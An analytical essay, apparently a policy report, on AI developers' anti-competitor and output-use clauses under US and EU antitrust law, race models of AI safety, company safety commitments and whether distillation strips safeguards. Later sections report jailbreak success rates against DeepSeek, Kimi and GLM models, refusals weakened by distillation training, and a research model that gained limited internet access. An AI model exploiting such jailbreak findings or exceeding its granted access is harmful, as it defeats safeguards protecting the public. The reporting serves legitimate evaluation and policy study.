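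In 2023, the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the states' case, although the Justice Department had supported the states. The court called Boasberg's reasoning persuasive. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023), it analyzed the 2011 rule as possible exclusive dealing, in which a firm requires others not to deal with its competitors. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Boasberg (2024) then granted Meta judgment on the FTC's remaining claim about the APIs. In November 2025, after a trial about Instagram and WhatsApp, he ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly.

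Most anti-competitor clauses in AI terms are on the lawful side of Boasberg's line, because customers can also buy a rival's model. A developer would cross that line if it sold access only to companies that used no other model.

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a bank uses Claude for customer service and also sells a small coding tool built on another developer's model. If Anthropic threatened to close the bank's account unless it withdrew the tool, Anthropic would be using access to Claude to control a product that doesn't use Claude. Boasberg quoted the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who defines a simple refusal partly as one based on a status that the other firm cannot readily change. The bank could easily withdraw a minor product, so the threat would look less like a refusal to help a competitor and more like pressure to leave a market. Anthropic's clause does not go that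 far, because it covers only competing products that customers build using its services.

Anthropic's 2025 reduction of Windsurf's access is also hard to classify, because Anthropic acted partly on reports that OpenAI might buy the company. This would have been an ordinary refusal to supply a rival if OpenAI had already owned Windsurf, but Windsurf was still independent. A monopolist that cut off every startup that negotiated with a particular competitor would make it harder for that competitor to buy startups, which is closer to what the Lorain newspaper did. A court might still find the comparison strained, since selling a company is very different from buying advertising. Anthropic was also far from being a monopolist.

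### The European test

European law on this question developed from *Bronner v. Mediaprint* (1998), in which the publisher of a small Austrian daily, with less than 4% of national circulation, wanted to pay to use a much larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned something indispensable. The network was not indispensable, because the publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks. The publisher would also have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a daily as large as its rival's, not just that it was too small to afford its own.

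*Microsoft v. Commission* (2007) made the test somewhat easier to meet. Microsoft had refused to give competitors the technical information their server software needed to work properly with Windows computers. The court in Luxembourg upheld the European Commission's finding of abuse. The Commission had to prove only that the refusal risked eliminating effective competition, not that every competitor would disappear. It was also enough that the refusal held back technical development at consumers' expense, even though nobody could identify a specific new product it had blocked.

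In *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025), known as the Android Auto case, the Court of Justice limited *Bronner*. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel asked Google to make it work with an app for finding and booking charging stations, and Google declined. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €100 million. Google argued that Enel's app did not depend on Android Auto because drivers could use it on their phones. The Court ruled that access must be indispensable only when a dominant firm built something for its own use. If the firm built it so that other companies could use it, refusing access can be an abuse even if those companies could survive without it.

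The Court still allowed a dominant firm to refuse access if it would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise, the firm may take a reasonable time to provide access and charge an appropriate fee.

This matters a great deal for AI developers, because an API for outside customers is built for other companies to use. A developer that keeps its model entirely to itself could still rely on *Bronner*. European law thus has a version of the American problem, since a firm takes on more duties when it gives other companies access.

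### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission's case against Meta is the first major test of these rules for AI assistants. Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their systems to WhatsApp, for example to send customers order notifications. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta's terms did not limit other companies' general-purpose AI assistants until October 15, 2025, when Meta introduced a policy banning them. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) explained that the ban took effect on January 15 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. Before then, people could also use ChatGPT, Perplexity, and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

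The Commission issued formal objections in February 2026. In March, Meta let the other assistants back in for a fee. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. In April, the Commission said it intended to restore the old terms. Meta offered a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

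On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on its earlier terms within five working days. These interim measures last until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

The Commission found only that Meta had broken the law "at first sight". It considered Meta dominant in consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It described the ban as refusing access to infrastructure that Meta had developed for third parties and previously opened to them. It treated the later fee as equivalent to the ban. The wording about developing infrastructure for third parties closely follows the Android Auto ruling.

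Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a law firm's commentary, agrees that abuse is easier to establish when a firm withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. But it expects the main case to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to the competing assistants. That would be difficult to prove, because people can also use ChatGPT through its own app and website. After the Android Auto ruling, the Commission may not need to prove that WhatsApp is indispensable, but it would still have to show that losing WhatsApp harms competition. An assistant without a popular app of its own, such as Luzia, may be better evidence of that harm than ChatGPT.

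Meta objects that the order gives OpenAI and other huge companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection has some force, since the Android Auto ruling lets a dominant firm charge an appropriate fee. Ribera answers that the order only makes Meta return to what it was already doing. That is a good reason for a temporary order but a weaker one for permanent free access.

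The Commission published the full decision on October 20. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fees restored real access. Meta had appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the main investigation is still open. The Commission could lose the appeal. In 2001 it imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, and a court suspended them within months.

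### Would a former customer win against an AI developer?

The Brookings commentary *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026) predicts that US antitrust law will do little for customers whom AI developers cut off. It notes that *Trinko* generally protects even monopolists that refuse to deal with rivals. It also argues that cutoffs may achieve little for now because customers can switch to a comparable model.

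The facts of an AI cutoff differ from those of the Facebook and WhatsApp cases in ways that help each side.

| | Facebook's APIs | WhatsApp for Business | A large AI model's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of access | Free | Free for AI assistants, then a fee | A fee for each token |
| Original terms for competitors | Competitors welcome | No limits on AI assistants | Usually some restriction |
| What a competitor loses | An easy way to find users | A way to reach users | The model its product runs on |
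| Alternatives | Finding users without Facebook | Its own app or website, other messaging apps | Other developers' models |
| Legal result | No violation that a court would stop | Temporary order to restore access | No known case |

Suppose the startup with the coding assistant has bought answers for two years from Birch, the hypothetical developer with a 60% market share. The assistant becomes popular, and Birch, which sells its own coding tool, closes the startup's account.

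The startup would first have to prove monopoly power, and against today's developers it would probably fail. Brookings cites estimates that Anthropic had 40% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A 40% share is too low for a monopoly under US law and near the bottom of the range in which the European Commission has found dominance. The startup would have a better chance against Birch, especially in Europe.

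The startup has much stronger evidence of earlier voluntary dealing than Vine had, because Birch sold to it willingly, and presumably at a profit, for two years. Birch could reply that its terms always excluded competitors, so it never agreed to supply one. But if Birch knew what the startup was building and kept taking its money, a court might reasonably look at what Birch did rather than at an old clause. The startup could also easily show that Birch still sells the same model to other customers.

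The analysis is different for abilities that a developer never sold. Anthropic held back some research skills when it trained Claude Fable 5.2, so it didn't take them away from any customer. A rival that wanted those skills would have the same problem as the competitors in *Trinko*.

Facebook's APIs were free, and ITIF's *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al* (2022), which supported Facebook, argued that the company could not have given up short-term profit by closing them. An AI developer that cuts off a paying rival cannot use that argument, because it loses the rival's fees, though it may win the rival's users.

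Suppose the startup pays Birch $10 million a year for answers that cost Birch $6 million to produce. Birch gives up $4 million in profit by closing the account. If all the startup's users moved to Birch's coding tool, Birch would earn $15 million from them, so it comes out ahead if more than about 27% of them move. If 40% move, Birch gains $6 million and loses $4 million, so it has sacrificed nothing overall. If only 10% move, Birch is $2.5 million worse off, which gives the startup some evidence of sacrifice.

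The test is therefore more lenient toward a cutoff that succeeds in taking a rival's users than toward one that fails. Besanson's economic model suggests this would matter in practice, because a developer in the model worsens a competitor's access only when it expects to gain overall. The startup might argue that the court should look only at Birch's API business. Novell made a similar argument in *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), after Microsoft withdrew technical information that Novell's WordPerfect word processor needed to work well with Windows 95. The Tenth Circuit considered all of Microsoft's profits, including those from its own office software, and ruled for Microsoft.

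Birch may also have an innocent explanation. It might be short of computing power and able to sell that capacity to someone else, or it might suspect the startup of distillation. One believable alternative could end the case in a court that asks whether harming competition was the only conceivable reason for refusing to deal.

**Indispensability and substitutes.** Good substitutes make it hard for the startup to prove monopoly power or harm to competition, even though the American test does not formally require it to show that Birch's model is indispensable. Brookings names GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 as comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for coding, and says that Zhipu's GLM-5, an inexpensive Chinese model with downloadable weights, has similar coding abilities. A startup that can change models in a few weeks is only inconvenienced. The harm is greater if its customers insist on Claude, or if it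 has spent a year adapting its product to how one model behaves.

These alternatives would defeat the startup's claim under *Bronner*, but they might not under the Android Auto ruling if Birch is dominant, because Birch built its API for other companies. Birch could argue that it never opened the API to competitors, unlike Meta, whose terms did not exclude them. But Google had not opened Android Auto to charging apps either, and that did not protect it. The startup would still need evidence that the cutoff could harm competition, and the alternatives would weaken that evidence.

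European law would let Birch protect its model's security, so it could probably cut off a company that used false accounts to collect training data. That justification does not apply to a startup that openly pays for answers and shows them to programmers. To cut off the startup, Birch would have to explain what the startup's product puts at risk besides Birch's sales.

Brookings' prediction is therefore right for the cutoffs so far, though its reference to *Trinko* makes the customers' position look slightly worse than it is. A cut-off API customer can prove that it had earlier dealings with the developer, which were missing in *Trinko*, and can show that the developer, unlike Facebook, gave up a source of revenue. The customer would more likely lose because the developer had no monopoly or expected to profit from the cutoff right away.

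Brookings' point about substitutes is reassuring only while several comparable models are available, because a cutoff then does limited harm even though the law allows it. If one developer pulled far ahead, its model would be much harder to replace and customers would need legal protection more, but *Trinko* would still allow most refusals to supply it.

Customers could also lose access even if no firm has a monopoly. Brookings notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might all enforce their restrictions as they move into the same business applications. If they agreed to do this, Section 1 of the Sherman Act could apply. If each decided independently, an American court would judge each refusal separately and probably allow them all. A startup refused by all three would then depend on open-weight models, whose licenses may have their own restrictions.

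Even a good claim might succeed too late to help. The Commission issued its order nearly five months after Meta banned rival assistants, and it had used its interim powers only once before under the current rules. An assistant that loses WhatsApp still works elsewhere in the meantime, but a coding tool that loses its only model stops working the same day. A second supplier it has already tested therefore protects a startup better than a right to sue the first.

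## Does concentration make developers invest more in safety?

A developer whose license terms hinder its rivals might argue that a market with fewer competitors is safer. This could be true even if US courts reject it as an antitrust defense, but a developer without close competitors might also become careless.

### A race that the least careful team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the race argument as a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

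A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can easily overtake the others by dropping its precautions.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own, and all *n* teams start with the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. However, it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those victories are now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

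*s* = *µ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose total safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

Information increases the probability of disaster in this example. The table shows this probability, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for the same values of *µ* and *e*.

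| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, while a lead of 1 allows total safety. A wider lead directly makes the leader more careful, which is the best theoretical argument for letting it hold back its rivals.

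Adding teams can lower the risk. If *µ* is 6, *e* is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model, points to an opposite effect, in which a larger group is more likely to include a team that skips precautions and wins.

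The model leaves out much of what a real company considers. It has a single finish line, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months. Its teams also have no customers who might leave after an accident.

### What a month of testing is worth

Suppose a company has finished a model and could test it for another month before release. Testing would save it an expected $8 million by preventing accidents. A monopolist would lose only $2 million by waiting, so it tests. A company with a close rival would lose $10 million because some customers would sign up with the rival, so it releases the model immediately.

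But customers can also switch to the rival after an accident. If testing saves the company another 5 by preventing them from leaving, it is worth 13, and the competing company tests too.

| Company | Testing saves | Delay costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 8 | 2 | Tests |
| Company with a rival | 8 | 10 | Releases |
| Company with a rival, if customers leave after accidents | 13 | 10 | Tests |

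Competition therefore makes both delays and accidents more costly for a company, and its effect on safety investment depends on which cost rises more. Customers can punish an accident only if they hear about it and can tell which company was responsible. They also have little reason to punish harm to other people. If an accident would cost strangers 50, none of the companies in the table would count that cost unless the law made them pay it.

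In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expected customers, liability law and regulation to push AI companies toward safety, but less strongly than in most other industries, because customers can't easily judge a complex model and much of the harm may fall on third parties. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety work. The three think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of a failure.

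They also acknowledge that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters later can save money by learning from the leader's research. Distillation is one way to do this, and an output-use ban is meant to prevent it. If the ban works, being first and moving quickly become more valuable.

### When competitors will both be careful

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a problem of cooperation. Two companies may both prefer a careful industry, but each may fear that the other will rush. A company should be careful if

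*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the probability that the other company is careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone rushes, and *d* if both rush. Cooperation becomes more likely if *p*, *a* or *b* rises, or if *c* or *d* falls.

Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4. Both companies do better if both are careful than if both rush, but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that liability for accidents reduces *c* to 8. A company will then be careful if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will be too.

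A license clause that bans copying could also help. If it reduces how much a careful company loses to a careless one, *b* might rise from 0 to 2, and the required trust would fall from 67% to 50%. In practice, the clause protects only the company whose outputs are worth copying. Askell and colleagues also argue that cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close together, because each has more to gain by not cooperating.

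### How many competitors, and how far behind?

In most recent models of AI races, more competitors mean more risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

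Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons developers speed up. A developer that speeds up bears only part of the extra danger, since a catastrophe would also ruin its competitors. It also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In his calculations, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. The probability is 6% if three developers instead follow a common pace that maximizes their joint profits.

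These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of a head start so that three developers would race at the speed in that scenario. The more useful result is that a careful leader reduces the risk much less if its competitors don't slow down too. If only one of the three slows to the common pace, the risk falls to 57%, a drop that is 27% of the reduction all three could achieve together.

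The size of the leader's advantage matters as well as the number of competitors. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If one of two equal developers gets slightly cheaper computing power, the overall probability of avoiding a disaster can fall, because the favored developer spends more on performance and a more capable system is harder to make safe. But if the favored developer's computing power becomes cheap enough, the other developer can hardly compete, and the favored one can make its system very safe.

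The comparison is imperfect because an output-use ban raises the rival's costs instead of lowering the leader's. But the comparison still suggests that a clause giving a leader a small advantage might do more harm than one giving it a large advantage or none.

A leader may also slow down without any such advantage if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider two companies that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If AI capabilities get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when this risk is low, but when it is high, the leader eventually stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

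In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot respond to a rival that abandons restraint. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models competition between states, finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close.

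The companies left behind could become less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a game with at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but added to that player's own risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, or after their opponent had chosen it.

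This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers had predicted that players would respond to the level of risk and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. They found the effect of falling behind in a later exploratory analysis. Every game also had two players, so the experiment did not compare competition with monopoly. And a competitor that is very far behind may give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another theoretical study of states, a weak state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

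### Why a monopolist might be careless

The testing example assumed that a monopolist saves as much from preventing accidents as a competing developer does, which may overstate the monopolist's savings. If 7 of the 8 saved came from keeping customers who would otherwise leave, a monopolist whose customers had nowhere else to go would save only 1. That is less than the 2 it loses by waiting, so it would not test.

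Vipra and Korinek argue that companies have less reason to invest in quality in general when customers cannot easily switch. Employees also have less influence if there is no comparable company to move to. Felstead (2026) recounts in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that when Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic the same month. His complaint supports the view that commercial pressure harms safety, but his move shows that competition also gives dissatisfied safety researchers somewhere else to work. If there were only one developer, its accident rate would also be harder to judge, because there would be no other developer to compare it with.

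*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which competition increases safety investment. One AI developer sells a language model to several companies, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can reduce such errors by collecting more training data. Fewer errors lower its costs and let it take business from the others, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. The AI developer may invest too little, because the agencies keep some of the benefit of its safety work.

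Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that fierce competition should encourage developers to prevent many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. This seems right, because a developer learns quickly from its customers that a chatbot is rude or invents refund policies, but may get no such warning about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

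The number of developers also affects how failures spread. Suppose that every model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that the fault affects all users at once, and they have no substitute. If five developers each serve a fifth of the users and their faults are independent, the chance that everyone is affected falls to 0.001%, but the chance that at least one model is faulty rises to 41%. Having five developers is therefore safer if the main worry is that hospitals, banks and shops all fail together, while having one is safer if a single faulty model could cause a catastrophe.

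Concentration might not slow AI development. Vipra and Korinek point out that a monopolist could spend its high profits on more chips and researchers, and so reach dangerous capabilities sooner than several poorer companies would.

### Evidence from banks and airlines

Economists have studied competition and risk in banking for decades without reaching agreement. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) found that large US banking companies with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer. Keeley argued that a bank with valuable future profits has more to lose by failing, so banks had less reason to be careful as competition reduced those profits.

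Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises*, compared 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. Banking crises were less likely in countries with more concentrated banking systems, but more likely where regulations and institutions restricted competition. Concentration is therefore not the same as a lack of competition, and measuring only one may give a misleading answer about the other.

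*Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal, 2006) found the opposite, that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. This held both for about 2,500 US banks in 2003 and for banks in 134 non-industrialized countries from 1993 to 2004. One explanation is that banks with market power charge higher interest, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects.

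Research on airlines suggests that profitability affects safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially the smaller ones. However, accident rates continued to fall after the United States increased competition by removing most controls on fares and routes in 1978. Aircraft and safety equipment were improving at the same time, and the government kept its safety rules, so this doesn't prove that competition was harmless.

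Keeley's argument about future profits probably applies to AI to some extent, because a leading developer with a valuable business has a strong reason to avoid an accident that would destroy it. Rose's findings apply more directly to developers behind the leader, since a license clause that makes a rival poorer could leave that rival with less money for safety.

Banking and aviation differ from AI in two large ways, though. Banks and airlines have detailed safety rules and inspectors, so even a struggling company cannot cut its precautions very far. They also fail often enough for economists to count the failures. There has been no AI catastrophe, so nobody can estimate from past cases how market structure affects the risk of one.

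### What AI companies promise

Leading developers have tied some of their safety commitments to what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

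Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that if a competitor was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

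These exceptions are direct evidence that competition affects safety policy. Each is reasonable for a company that would otherwise stop alone. But if every developer has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic's revised promise also fits the race argument, since it makes delay depend on being ahead. Anthropic would decide both whether it was ahead and whether the danger was significant, which makes the promise less reassuring.

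OpenAI's charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Felstead observes that the charter gives no measurable criteria for when this would apply. (It could also raise antitrust problems.)

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several competitors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. Such support may be self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that a company under pressure to rush may want a rule that also slows its competitors.

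The agreement that followed was much weaker. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they agreed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

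### What they give up

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders usually cannot check whether they keep promises to invest in it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very advanced AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that amount.

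OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence because they delayed the company's work. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access.

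OpenAI paused even though it had close competitors, so competition does not make delay impossible. But both pauses were short. The one in September followed a specific failure that OpenAI needed to fix anyway, and continuing might have led to a more expensive accident. The pauses do not show that OpenAI would delay for months over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe.

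The companies with the best grades were also among the market leaders. Perhaps their revenue lets them pay for more safety work, or perhaps their customers demand it. They might also get better grades just because they publish more, since the index relies heavily on public documents. Eight companies are too few to separate the effect of market position from differences in management, nationality and business model. The low grades for catastrophe prevention suggest that leading the market has not been enough to solve that problem.

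The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share. It also finds limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary measures work in the long term.

### What a clause that slows rivals can buy

In the earlier example, a month of testing saves the company 8 and the delay costs it 10. If an output-use ban puts its rival further behind and lowers the cost of delay to 7, testing becomes worthwhile, with a net gain of 1. If the ban lowers that cost only to 9, the company still releases the model without testing.

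Even at 7, the developer would spend the month making the model more capable instead if that brought a net gain of 3. The usual competitive restrictions limit what customers and rivals may do. They do not require the developer to test its models, hire safety researchers or delay anything.

A clause might also intensify the race before anyone has won it. In Gan's calculations, the risk with three developers falls from 75% to 49% if the value of a head start halves, and rises to 81% if it doubles. An output-use ban is meant to make a lead last longer, so it could push developers to work harder for that lead. Gan also considers the opposite extreme, in which all developers immediately publish everything they learn about building more capable models. None of them can then get ahead, and they slow to the common pace. Real open releases fall far short of this, and they can give dangerous capabilities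 to people outside the group. Still, the result suggests that protecting a leader doesn't necessarily slow the race.

The effect on safety therefore depends on when the clause starts to apply. A developer with a large, secure lead can take more care without being overtaken, so a clause that preserves its lead may improve safety. When several developers are close together, the same clause makes first place more valuable to all of them.

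A competitive restriction gives the leading developer no extra time for testing if rivals ignore it. If US security agencies are right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, Moonshot ignored such a restriction.

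## Do the clauses make AI safer, and do they make it harder to check?

Anthropic defends output-use bans on safety grounds, arguing that a distilled copy may gain dangerous abilities without the original's refusals. This is plausible. A company that wants a better programming model asks the original model programming questions, which it rarely refuses, so its answers demonstrate plenty of skill and contain hardly any refusals. But the company can then train the copy to refuse harmful requests. If it doesn't, the weak safeguards result as much from that choice as from distillation.

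### Government tests of the accused developers

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models. It used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, but the government's interest in promoting that message can hardly explain such a large gap.

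CAISI's published findings do not explain why DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, and its later tests suggest that distillation is not the whole explanation. Z.ai, like DeepSeek, is one of six Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distillation. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the open-weight model complied with few of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. If distillation by itself removed safeguards, GLM-5.2 should have been about as weak as DeepSeek's R1-0528. The comparison is rough, though, because GLM-5.2 came out a year later and there is no public measure of how much either company distilled.

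GLM-5.2 also had a serious gap. It never refused to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, when the task did not sound openly malicious. *Security Stress Test* reports that DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro refused every harmful request the research group FAR.AI made directly, but that an old, publicly known jailbreak worked on it unchanged. Both companies evidently wanted their models to refuse obvious requests, but did not care enough to make the refusals reliable.

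Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so the results don't show that K3 was less safe than they were.

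K3 was also much less capable at hacking. It failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. In the simulated network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because American developers block many requests for exploits, which would leave a distiller with few good examples. If so, the original developer's safeguards against misuse also partly protect against copying.

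A model also learns from its own developer. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. That difference is very unlikely to have come from an American teacher model.

### Which traits pass through distillation

Controlled experiments better separate the effect of distillation from a developer's other choices, but nearly all of them use small models.

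Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with small models that already refused most harmful requests. They trained each one on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, using either reference answers alone or reference answers plus a larger teacher's word-by-word probabilities. For each model, the table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer on the test where distillation did the most damage.

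| Student model | Test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Trained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher did slightly more damage, so copying a stronger model was not the main problem.

The format of the examples mattered a great deal. The table's figures are for examples formatted as chats. When Gemma and its teacher got the same examples as plain text, Gemma's rate rose only to 19.2%. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. But in their Llama and Gemma experiments, the damage was small when only the student used the chat format, so the combination of the teacher's and student's formats seems to matter more. In either case, the second developer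 chooses the format.

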